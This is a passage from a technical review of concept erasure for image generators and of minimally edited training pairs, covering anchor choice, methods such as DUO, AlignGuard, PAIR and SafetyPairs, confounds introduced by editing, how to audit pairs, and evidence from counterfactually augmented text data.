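A language model first proposes siblings. A second language model estimates how strongly each candidate evokes words that people associate with the target, and the procedure keeps the candidates with the weakest associations. The procedure then substitutes each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts about the target and picks the one that makes the most natural sentences. The runners-up go on a list of neighbours that the retention term protects. The choices are often what a person would pick, such as avocado for banana, excavator for garbage truck,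 and Batman for Spider-Man.

In an experiment on ten targets, the researchers varied only the type of anchor. The percentages show how far the edited model's average scores for the target and for its neighbours fell below the original model's.

| Type of anchor | Example for "corgi" | Fall for the target | Fall for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | Pembroke corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% |
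| Looks similar | shiba inu | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| General or empty | dog | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | poodle | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | banana | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Sibling anchors suppressed the target slightly more than general anchors did, and damaged neighbouring concepts slightly less. Unrelated anchors suppressed the target most but did about twice as much damage to neighbouring concepts, so the best choice depends on how much damage a developer will accept.

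A larger test on nine objects showed a bigger difference. With the chosen siblings, a classifier recognised the target in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 35.6% when the anchor was always "ground". Recognition of neighbouring concepts was about the same, at 92.5% and 91.6%. However, the sibling runs used a retention list of neighbours, while the "ground" runs used a list of random concepts, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference.

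For other kinds of target, the gains were smaller or did more harm to the concepts meant to be kept. Under one editing method, replacing the anchor "a person" with individually chosen anchors reduced recognition of erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7% and barely reduced recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept. For painters, using a contrasting style as the anchor removed the target style more thoroughly than using "art", but it also slightly weakened the styles meant to be kept.

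The anchor for nudity was "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", with a similar phrase about planting flowers for sexual content. Under the same editing method, a detector found 15 exposed body parts in the test pictures, compared with 75 for the anchor "a person wearing clothes". Armpits, bellies and feet account for 33 of the 75 but only 6 of the 15. The long sleeves confound the comparison, because part of the drop comes from covering skin that isn't nudity, such as the armpits a sleeveless top would show. Pictures of everyday scenes also got worse, with FID (a measure of distance from a reference set of images, where lower is better) rising from 25.8 to 31.6.

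### Splitting a broad concept

No single sibling concept covers all of violence, because a gunshot wound and a haunted house have little in common. Park and colleagues split violence into four facets. For each facet, they made pairs from 64 unsafe pictures and trained a small set of additional weights. They then merged the four sets. The last column of this table lists possible side effects of the wording, not measured results.

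| Facet | Unsafe prompt | Counterpart prompt | What else might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | "a man, bleeding" | "a man, in comfort" | posture, surroundings, expression |
| Suffering | "a man, suffering" | "a man, enjoying" | sad and neutral expressions |
| Guns | "a man, with a gun" | "a man, with peace" | uniforms, objects in the hand |
| Horror | "horror" | "comfort" | darkness, colour, the whole subject |

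The counterpart for suffering changes more than it needs to. A man who has stopped suffering might look calm, but "enjoying" suggests he is happy. A model trained on such pairs could learn to make people smile, even when the prompt describes a funeral or a tired nurse. The counterpart for bleeding has a similar problem, since the same man without a wound needn't be comfortable. Because three of the four unsafe prompts name a man, the pairs provide little evidence about violence involving women.

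Park and colleagues also tested things similar to blood, comparing pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam before and after the training. They concluded that their method preserves such things well. This is a sensible test for damage to red liquids, but it can't reveal a change in people's expressions.

Their method blocked violence less completely than nudity, and they attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex. The test may also have covered more than the pairs did. They used GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to judge whether each picture might offend, insult, threaten or otherwise cause anxiety. A picture of a strangling with no blood or gun could count as violence in that test, though it fits the four facets only loosely.

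### Writing the choice down first

Most of these problems are visible in the wording, before anyone makes a picture. A developer can catch them by writing down the concept, its facets and its counterparts first. For guns, that could work as follows:

1. Define the target in one sentence and settle the borderline cases. Does a water pistol count, or a musket in a museum?
2. List the facets, such as handguns, rifles and guns in holsters, and note which of them can appear without the others.
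3. List the neighbours to keep. Generate some pictures of guns and see what a classifier mistakes them for, as Bui and colleagues did with dogs. Power drills, cameras and unarmed soldiers are likely candidates.
4. For each facet, write at least two counterparts that keep as much of the scene as possible. The same man could hold a drill in one and an umbrella in the other. Reject any counterpart that would be a bad answer to a request for the target.
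5. Next to each counterpart, write down what else changes, and decide whether it belongs to the target. If the soldier's uniform disappears along with the rifle, either rewrite the counterpart so that he keeps it or plan a tie between an unarmed soldier and an unarmed civilian.
6. If no counterpart is acceptable, record that too. Training on the unsafe pictures alone is then an option, with the neighbours from step 3 in the retention term.

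## Making the pairs and finding unintended differences

A written counterpart, such as the same man holding an umbrella instead of a gun, needs a picture that matches the first one in everything else. Real photographs rarely come in such pairs, so researchers generate them. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the first picture they carry over to the second.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest method is to generate two pictures from the same starting noise, one from the prompt "a naked woman in a forest" and one from "a dressed woman in a forest". Although only one word differs, the second picture may show a different woman in a different pose, among different trees. The prompt affects every denoising step, including the early ones that settle the layout, and each later step builds on the result. Park and colleagues found that swapping words often changed unrelated features of the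 picture, so they turned to editing.

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, still builds its pairs from prompts, because this works automatically for hundreds of concepts. It starts with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. For each concept, a language model writes prompts that describe a scene containing it, then rewrites each prompt to remove every reference to the concept while changing as little else as possible. The image model to be made safer then generates an image from each prompt. The dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of prompts, including 15,690 for training.

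A small change to the prompt can still change the picture a lot, and an unsafe prompt doesn't always produce an unsafe picture. Automatic detectors flagged only 51% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe prompts in the test set. If the training prompts give similar results, about half of the pairs have a dispreferred picture that a detector wouldn't flag. Unless these pairs are filtered out, they train the model to prefer one harmless picture to another, and every systematic difference between the preferred and dispreferred pictures is a confound.

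Even these loosely matched pairs worked better than pairs with cruder counterparts. After training on them, detectors flagged 7% of the pictures the model made from unsafe prompts, compared with 21% when the counterpart was a black image and 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. The black image also made everyday pictures worse, raising FID from 71.0 to 85.4. Liu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary safe picture of an unrelated scene, so the experiment shows that a realistic counterpart works better than a black image or a warning sign, but not how closely it has to match the unsafe picture.

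We also can't tell from Patel and colleagues whether edited pairs would have worked better for AlignGuard. They compare AlignGuard with DUO but train both on the same edited pairs, so they are comparing training objectives.

### Adding noise and redrawing

DUO makes the second picture out of the first with an editing technique called SDEdit. For nudity, Park and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Generate a picture from the prompt "naked", with a guidance strength ($w$ in the sampling formula) of 7.5.
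2. Add noise to it up to step $0.75\,T$, where $T$ is the last step of the full noise schedule.
3. Remove the noise with the prompt "dressed" and the *negative prompt* "naked", again at strength 7.5.
4. Run NudeNet, a nudity detector, on both pictures. Generate new ones if the first shows no nudity or the second shows some.

In standard implementations, a negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in the sampling formula. Each step of the redrawing then uses

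$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{naked}) + 7.5\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{dressed}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{naked})\bigr)$$

which moves the picture towards "dressed" and away from "naked" at the same time.

Three quarters of the schedule is a lot of noise. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.06 at that step, so the model starts redrawing from

$$x_t = 0.24\,x_0 + 0.97\,\epsilon$$

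Large shapes and areas of colour survive this, and these are the "similar coarse features" that Park and colleagues promise. Fine detail mostly doesn't survive. The woman's position and pose and the rough arrangement of the trees stay the same, but the model generates a new face, new hands and new leaves.

Adding less noise would preserve her face, but it might also preserve the nudity, because a naked body is a large area of skin colour, and such areas survive moderate noise. With the maximum amount of noise, almost nothing of the first picture is left, and SDEdit becomes ordinary generation from a new prompt. The amount of noise needed should depend on the concept. Brushstrokes are fine detail, so a little noise could remove them and leave a painting's composition intact.

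Patel and colleagues used a strength of 0.6 for both nudity and celebrities, which makes the mixture about $0.40\,x_0 + 0.92\,\epsilon$. They repeated the nudity experiment at other strengths and found that the choice made little difference. After training, they counted how many exposed body parts a detector found in pictures for risky prompts. They also measured how much the pictures for harmless prompts had changed, using LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look.

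This is reassuring about the removal of nudity, but it's weak evidence that the quality of the match doesn't matter. LPIPS measures how much a picture has changed, not in which direction. If training on rougher pairs made everyone's skin slightly smoother, or shifted every scene slightly towards daylight, the average score might barely change. General harmless prompts are also a poor test of the effect on swimwear, where a poor match would probably do the most damage. The retention term on the clothed pictures may also have hidden differences between the strengths. A stricter test would turn that term off and score neighbouring concepts separately.

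### Giving an editor instructions

Newer editing models change a picture according to a written request, such as "put clothes on this person". They can copy from the whole original, not just from what remains visible under noise, so faces and backgrounds are more likely to stay the same.

PAIRed Erasing (PAIR), the method in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe–Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-weighted Adaptation* (2026), relies on such editors. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from prompts like "A photo of a nude person", and a classifier discards those that don't clearly show the target. For nudity, an editor called RealEdit then adds clothes to the person. For painting styles and objects, ICEdit changes the style to a general one or removes the object. The researchers then discard pairs whose pictures are too dissimilar. They measure similarity with scores such as SSIM,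 which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and DINO, which compares the features that a vision network extracts from each picture. They use 1,000 pairs for each concept.

A similarity score can show that an editor has replaced the forest with a beach, but not that it has failed to make any edit, because two identical pictures get a perfect score. Among successful edits, smaller changes also score higher. Dressing a distant figure alters a few patches, while dressing someone in a close-up alters most of them, so a strict threshold would remove the close-ups. A tight beige top would also score higher than a red coat because it changes the picture less.

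*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) checks for the two kinds of mistake separately. The procedure starts from real unsafe photographs, each with a written explanation of what makes it unsafe. GPT-4o turns the explanation into a short editing instruction, and the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext carries it out four times with different random seeds. A language model also writes about five yes-or-no questions for each picture. Some concern things that should have changed, such as whether the man is holding a gun, and others concern things that should have stayed the same, such as whether there is a flag behind him. GPT-4o then answers the questions from the edited picture, and a single wrong answer rules the picture out. If all four attempts fail, the procedure tries a new instruction, up to three instructions in total.

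Helbling and colleagues deliberately ask the checker concrete questions and never ask whether the picture is safe, because models are bad at judging safety when two pictures are nearly alike. In one of their examples, the check detected an unnecessary change the editor had made to a flag's appearance.

Of all the edits, 72% failed the automatic questions, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest after looking at them, so only about 22% passed both checks ($0.28 \times 0.77$). Editors have probably improved since 2025, but these figures are a reason not to use an editor's output unchecked. The researchers' rejections also show that automatic questions aren't enough, because they cover only the features that somebody thought to ask about.

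The final collection has 1,510 pairs in nine safety categories. Helbling and colleagues used it to test and train classifiers, not image generators, although Patel and colleagues mention it as progress in building pairs for concept removal. Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models a written safety policy and asked whether each picture violated it. Accuracy was 0.2 to 5 percentage points lower than on a comparable collection of unpaired pictures, and no model exceeded 76%. The most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe.

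### Confounds that come from editing

Leaves that change at random from one pair to the next do no harm, because the changes average out. But there are several ways editing can create differences that point in the same direction in most pairs.

In DUO, PAIR and SafetyPairs, the safe picture is always the edited one. Helbling and colleagues chose this direction because an unsafe picture usually has one thing wrong with it, such as blood or a weapon, and removing that gives a more realistic result than adding it. PAIR also reports more consistent results when starting from the unsafe picture. But if editing leaves any trace, such as softer texture or a slight shift in colour, it appears only on the preferred side, and a generator could learn to make all its pictures look edited. AlignGuard's pairs don't have this problem because the image model generates both pictures from scratch, but the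 two pictures match much less closely.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling and colleagues trained simple classifiers on between 2 and 32 pictures per class, then added edited, safe versions of the unsafe pictures to the training data. The classifiers got better at judging unedited pictures, which suggests they hadn't mainly learned to spot editing. However, this may not apply to DUO's pairs, where every safe picture is the product of an edit, because the *SafetyPairs* training data also contained ordinary safe photographs. The larger training set may also account for part of the improvement.

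The editor's associations are another source of confounds. When SDEdit moves a picture away from "naked", it also removes other things the model links with the word, which might include bedrooms, soft light or long hair. When it moves a picture towards "dressed", it adds the clothes that the model draws most readily. Each counterpart can look reasonable on its own while the whole set leans towards daylight and business suits. Patel and colleagues see an advantage in letting the model make its own counterparts, because the training pictures then resemble what it already produces, but training then also rewards the model's stereotypes as if they were part of being safe.

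Filtering creates a different problem because it changes which scenes are in the set. A photograph drops out if all its edits fail, and these failures are unlikely to be random. A gun on a table is easy to remove cleanly, but violence is hard to remove from a crowd of fighting people because it is in everyone's posture. The remaining pairs would then show the concept where it is easiest to separate from its surroundings, so a model trained on them would get the least guidance where the two are hardest to tell apart.

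A filter also misses whatever its detector misses. Park and colleagues use NudeNet both to accept pairs and to measure how much nudity remains after training. If NudeNet misses nudity in oil paintings, for example, some of the pictures it accepts as clothed may contain it. Training would then treat that nudity as the preferred outcome, and the final test would miss it too. Detectors' results differ enough to make this a real concern. In the tests for PAIR, ImageGuard, a newer detector based on a multimodal language model, found nudity in 51.0% of the original Stable Diffusion's pictures for one set of prompts, while NudeNet found it in 29.7%. These figures can't both be accurate counts of the same thing, though they don't show which detector was right. PAIR uses ImageGuard both to select its pairs and as its main test, so it has the same weakness.

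A high similarity score doesn't rule out any of these confounds. Helbling and colleagues found that their pairs scored as more similar on a standard image encoder than the closest safe and unsafe pictures in an existing dataset. This shows that the differences are small, but a small difference that recurs in every pair can affect what a model learns more than a large one that varies at random.

### Rewriting text twice

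The same problem is easier to see in text. Suppose we want a pair of replies that differ only in flattery, so we ask a language model to remove the flattery from a reply that a person wrote. The model will probably also correct the spelling, make the sentences more uniform and add phrases common in its own output, so the edited reply will sound like a language model wrote it. Removing the compliments also makes the reply shorter, unless the model replaces them with something else. The two replies now differ in length and style as well as flattery.

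*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in measuring how much a single attribute, such as sentiment or complexity, affects a reward model's score. Comparing an original reply with its rewrite gives a biased estimate, because rewriting also changes other things that affect the score. *RATE* therefore rewrites the reply twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites.

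Here is an invented example. Suppose that flattery raises the score by 0.8, and that the language model's tidier style raises it by 1.4.

| Version of the reply | Flattering | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | the person's | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | no | the language model's | 5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | the language model's | 6.4 |

The original scores 0.6 less than the first rewrite, so a direct comparison suggests that flattery lowers the score. The second rewrite scores 0.8 more than the first, which is the true effect. Both of these versions have the language model's style, so it cancels out. In symbols, if $x$ is a flattering reply, $R$ is the score, and $x_0$ and $x_{01}$ are the first and second rewrites, the estimate is

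$$R(x_{01}) - R(x_0) \quad\text{instead of}\quad R(x) - R(x_0)$$

For replies that start without flattery, the same steps run in the opposite order.

The cancellation works only if the second rewrite doesn't change the style further. If each pass through the language model polished the text a little more, and the second pass added another 0.2 points to the score, the estimate would be 1.0 instead of 0.8. Style also has to affect the score by the same amount with and without flattery.

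More importantly, rewriting twice removes only the differences that any rewrite would introduce. If the language model adds exclamation marks whenever we ask for flattery, the second rewrite will contain them and the first won't, so we would count them as part of the effect of flattery. Similarly, editing an image twice would remove the traces of editing, but not changes to clothing that the editor makes whenever we ask it to change the concept.

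Reber and colleagues developed the method to measure reward models, but a similar approach might produce better training pairs. Instead of pairing a person's flattering reply with a rewrite, we could pair the two rewrites, so that both have the language model's style. With SDEdit, we could add noise to the naked picture, redraw it once as "dressed" and once as "naked", and pair the two results. Both pictures would then have gone through one edit of the same strength, and using the same noise for both should make them match more closely.

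All of this is still necessary even if you ask a language model for the smallest possible edit. AlignGuard's prompts came from such a request, but the images still varied freely. The edits that Srivastava and colleagues used could also change length. A language model can follow the instruction and still change two things if there is no natural way to change one without the other.

### Auditing a set of pairs

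Looking through the pairs one at a time will reveal a botched edit, but it's a poor way to find a confound, which may be too small to see in any single pair. An audit should therefore examine the two sides as groups. For the naked and dressed pictures, it could go like this:

1. **Measure what shouldn't differ.** Start with the side effects noted when choosing the counterpart, then add brightness, contrast, sharpness, apparent age, facial expression and setting. For each attribute, subtract the value for the naked picture from the value for the dressed one and average over all the pairs. Suppose the brightness differences vary by about 10 units from pair to pair (their standard deviation). With 256 pairs, the uncertainty in the average is $10/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.6$ units. An average difference of 2 units would be invisible in most individual pairs, but it's more than three times the uncertainty,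 so it's almost certainly real.

2. **Look for differences that nobody listed.** Cover the person with the same grey box in both pictures and train a small classifier to guess which picture is the preferred one from the background alone. Test it on pairs that it hasn't seen. If the backgrounds match, it should be right about half the time. If it's right for 83 of 128 new pairs, or 65%, the background contains a clue, and the generator can learn from it too. The box has to be large enough to cover the clothes, or their edges will give the answer away.

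3. **Ask people to name the difference.** Show them pairs without telling them what the target is, and have them write down everything that differs. If many of them mention the lighting before the clothes, the pairs need work. It also helps to show twenty dressed pictures next to twenty naked ones, because a shared tendency is easier to notice in a group. The people who checked the edits for *SafetyPairs* were the researchers themselves, who were judging whether each picture fitted its instruction. Someone who already knows the intended difference is more likely to overlook the others.

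4. **Check what the filters removed.** Sort the discarded pictures by type, such as close-ups, groups and paintings, and compare them with the ones that remain. If the filters have removed nearly all the close-ups, either edit some by hand or accept that the pairs provide no evidence about them.

5. **Add pairs in which the edit leaves the concept alone.** Take a picture of a dressed person that nobody has edited, run it through the same editor with a request that keeps the person dressed, and repeat the first two checks on the result. If it is as much sharper or brighter than its original as the dressed pictures are than the naked ones, the editor is the likely cause. Then include such pairs in the training data as ties, so that an edited picture no longer wins just because it was edited. Ties of this kind would correct for the traces of editing even if nobody can say what the traces are.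 They wouldn't correct for clothes or settings that the editor adds only when it dresses someone, which need ties of their own.

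## How many pairs, and how varied

A set of pairs can pass this whole audit and still cover only a small part of the concept. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs with no traces of editing, each showing a young woman photographed indoors, naked in one picture and dressed in the other. A model can make another thousand like them with little effort. Pairs with men, oil paintings or crowds would need new prompts, counterparts and checks, so we need to know whether the variety is worth the extra work.

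Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested *counterfactually augmented data*, which is training data plus minimally edited copies with changed labels. Those classifiers were small by today's standards and only had to pick a label, so their results are indirect evidence about image generators.

### The promise of small edits

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, some hinted at sarcasm with quotation marks, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65. This produced 2,440 usable pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

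The idea is the same as with the woman in the forest. Classifiers trained on ordinary reviews had learned that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. When a worker rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one, the word "horror" stays, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts either.

The table gives accuracy on reviews that weren't used to train the classifiers. The linear classifier uses only which words occur in a review, and BERT is a pretrained language model from 2018.

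| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of data. Replacing half of the original reviews with revised ones raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 33 percentage points on revised reviews and lowered it by 1.4 points on original ones. BERT's accuracy rose by 9 points on revised reviews and fell by 1.7 points on original ones. The revised reviews also improved BERT's accuracy on unedited text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

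In the same study, when two workers edited one review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%, so there was usually more than one way to make a small edit. BERT could distinguish original from revised reviews 77% of the time, so human edits leave detectable traces too.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used small edits for testing instead of training. A *contrast set* is a test example and a few close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. For example, a model sees two photographs and has to say whether one of them shows two chow dogs face to face. The variants change the dogs to cats, change two to three, or replace a photograph. Experts made contrast sets for ten datasets, and for most of these an edit took one to three minutes.

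Accuracy fell on all ten. On film reviews it fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and on a reading test that involves arithmetic the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. *Consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, was 77.8% for the reviews and 39.0% for the reading test. People did about as well on the edited reviews as on the original ones (93.9% and 94.3%), so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder.

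Gardner and colleagues advise experts to list the phenomena a dataset is supposed to cover, then make edits for each. The results then show which phenomena a model handles badly. In the reading test, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Gardner and colleagues also kept the contrast sets out of the training data, because a model could learn a new shortcut from the edits.

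### Edited data against ordinary data

That shortcut turned up in the other half of Kaushik and colleagues' data. The task there is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets:

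- 1,700 original examples;
- the same 1,700 plus their edited versions, 8,300 in total;
- 8,300 ordinary examples with no edits.

Huang and colleagues then tested the models on sentences from other kinds of text. Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data. They suspect the edits helped mainly by adding new wording, and the edits added less of it than fresh examples would. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals.

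On one test, a model trained on the edited set did worse than even one trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get many of these wrong. Crowd workers often write contradictions by negating something, and Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the edits strengthened this pattern. Contradictions made up a larger share of the examples with a negation word in the edited data than in the original data. When they ran the test, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. The workers had been asked for minimal edits, and adding "not" is a minimal edit, but so many workers made it that it created a confound.

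### What happens when edits cover only some features

Joshi and He explain the mixed results with a linear model. Every example has three groups of features and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The groups $x_1$ and $x_2$ are *robust*, meaning their relation to the label always holds. The group $x_s$ is *spurious*, meaning its relation to the label may disappear in new data. Given the label, the three groups vary independently with unit variance around $y\mu_1$, $y\mu_2$ and $y\mu_s$. For simplicity, let $\|\mu_1\|^2 + \|\mu_2\|^2 = 1$ and $\|\mu_s\|^2 = 1$.

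A classifier predicts the label as a weighted sum $w^\top x$, and least squares sets the weights to

$$w = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy]$$

In the original data, $\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mu$ and $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + \mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ stacks the three means and has squared length 2. This gives

$$\hat w = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\mu_1,\ \mu_2,\ \mu_s)$$

so the classifier relies on the spurious features as much as on the robust ones. The ideal classifier, which ignores them, is $w^* = \tfrac12(\mu_1, \mu_2, 0)$.

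A complete edit flips the label and moves both robust groups from around $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$ to around $-y\mu_1$ and $-y\mu_2$, but leaves $x_s$ unchanged. Across the examples and their edited copies, each value of $x_s$ appears equally often with both labels, so $x_s$ has zero correlation with the label. Its correlations with $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also zero. Least squares therefore gives $x_s$ no weight and returns exactly $w^*$, even if nobody has identified the spurious features.

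**Editing only $x_1$.** Now $x_2$ also stays put while the label flips. In this data it looks just like a spurious feature, and least squares drops it too:

$$w_{\text{inc}} = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{1+m},\ 0,\ 0\right), \qquad m = \|\mu_1\|^2$$

Here $m$ is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover.

We can compare the two classifiers by how far their predictions fall from those of $w^*$, as a mean squared difference, on new data in which $x_s$ has nothing to do with the label. For the classifier trained without edits, the difference is $\tfrac16(\mu_1^\top x_1 + \mu_2^\top x_2) - \tfrac13\mu_s^\top x_s$. The sum in brackets has a mean square of 2 and $\mu_s^\top x_s$ has a mean square of 1, so the error is $\tfrac{2}{36} + \tfrac19 = \tfrac16$. For the classifier trained on incomplete edits, the same calculation gives

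$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

This exceeds $\tfrac16$ whenever $m$ is below one half. If the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for no edits. If they cover three quarters, it is 0.07. Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767 instead of 0.5 because their proof omits a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited features. With either threshold, editing too few of the robust features can be worse than not editing.

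They don't work out what happens if different edits cover different features, but we can calculate it from the model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each carry half of the signal. If every edit changes $x_1$, the error is $\tfrac16$, no better than without edits. If half of the edits change $x_1$ and the other half change $x_2$, the error falls to $\tfrac1{22}$, or about 0.05, even though the number of edits is the same and each one is still incomplete.

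### Testing one kind of edit at a time

To see whether real classifiers behave like this, Joshi and He sorted the edited inference examples by type, such as swapping a word, inserting words or changing a quantity. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. They trained the baseline model on 1,400 ordinary examples.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
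|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved performance on the same type of edit and worsened it on nearly every other type. The model trained on insertions had the largest drop, losing 14 points on negation. Training on phrase changes did less harm, probably because that category is so broad that it includes many of the same edits as the others.

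In another experiment, they kept the total at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on text from other sources rose as the number of types grew. This is the most direct evidence that variety matters, because the amount of data stayed the same. When they collected more edited data without controlling its variety, it gave better results than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples and worse results beyond that. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, adding more edited data made results on new text worse.

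The damage mostly went away when edits made up a small part of the training data. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits, the model trained on insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline. The ordinary examples contained enough of the other cues to keep the model using them.

Stronger pretraining reduced the benefit of edits. BERT did slightly better on new text with edited data than with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse (70.0% against 73.8%). Current language models have had far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so I expect minimal edits to add even less for them, though a model that needs the edits less could still pick up a confound from them. Srivastava and colleagues' 2025 experiments on reward models at least point the same way, since edited pairs alone did worse than edited pairs with ties.

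### Features that change in every edit

Joshi and He's result concerns features that the edits miss. The opposite problem occurs when the edits nearly always change a harmless feature too. Dressing a naked person, for example, also covers bare skin. Research on detecting sexism has a close parallel.

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) sorted edits by whether they changed the most obvious sign of the concept, which for sexism is a gendered word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". Of the edits that made sexist posts harmless, 79% changed a gendered word. Only 10% involved negation, which can make a post harmless without removing the reference to women.

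A model trained on such edits can learn to treat the word "women" as a sign of sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this on sexist and non-sexist posts that mention gender. BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the non-sexist posts when trained on ordinary data and 37% when trained on edited data. The edited data also reduced the share of sexist posts it missed from 64% to 33%, so its overall score improved. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the edits had worked and miss that the model had become much more likely to flag harmless posts, such as a woman describing her own experience.

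The results for hate speech were more mixed. Training on edits raised the false alarm rate from 36% to 43% on tweets that mention a group, but lowered it from 24% to 8% on a test suite of short, carefully written cases. The model trained on edits accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other model had flagged. Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because more than half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, and many of those would have left the name of the group in place. When they compared types of edit, those that changed the name of the group caused the most false alarms. Mixing them with other types reduced the false alarms without lowering the overall score.

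For nudity, a counterpart that still shows a lot of skin, such as a swimsuit, is the equivalent of leaving "women" in the sentence. A set that mixes coats, dresses and swimsuits should do less damage to beach photos than one with only coats. In the toy example with nudity and skin, mixing counterparts this way reduced the penalty on the beach photo but didn't remove it, and ties were still necessary.

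### Does the edit have to be minimal?

If variety matters this much, it might be worth giving up some closeness to get it. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried this with film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They had a language model write a new sentence with the opposite opinion that still mentioned the same things as the original, such as the film, the plot or the actors, but could change everything else. For example, a complaint that a film wasted "the talents of the people involved" became praise for a film that makes its source material its own.

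With the same amount of training data, these loose edits gave 91.9% accuracy on Amazon reviews, as did minimal edits by people. Two automatic methods that made minimal edits gave 90.0% and 91.0%, and no edits gave 90.4%. The differences are small, but the loose edits did better than the automatic minimal edits on all eight test sets. This may be partly because the automatic minimal edits were poor. One of them turned "it's amazing they had the guts" into "it s unimpressive they had the guts", which doesn't change the opinion. The loose edits often failed too, and only about half of a sample reversed the opinion.

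When Howard and colleagues loosened the edits further by dropping the requirement to mention the same things, accuracy fell on nearly every test. Among the loose edits, the ones closer to the original worked better on contrast sets and on most text from other sources. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies between a minimal edit and an unrelated example. When they increased the number of edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on contrast sets of film reviews but levelled off on Amazon reviews.

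Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, got variety without choosing types of edit in advance. They searched Wikipedia for passages that nearly answer a question, and had a model write the question each passage does answer. "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club" led to questions about the women's team, the reserve team and the captain in 1994. A general list of edit types would not include "ask about the reserve team", because that edit makes sense only for this question.

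Adding 90,000 such questions to 90,000 ordinary ones raised the share of exactly right answers on biomedical questions from 35.9% to 42.9%, while the share on the original kind of question fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. Adding 90,000 questions about random passages instead lowered the biomedical score to 32.6%. So variety alone wasn't enough, and the new examples also had to be close to the old ones. About a quarter of the generated questions were still faulty after filtering.

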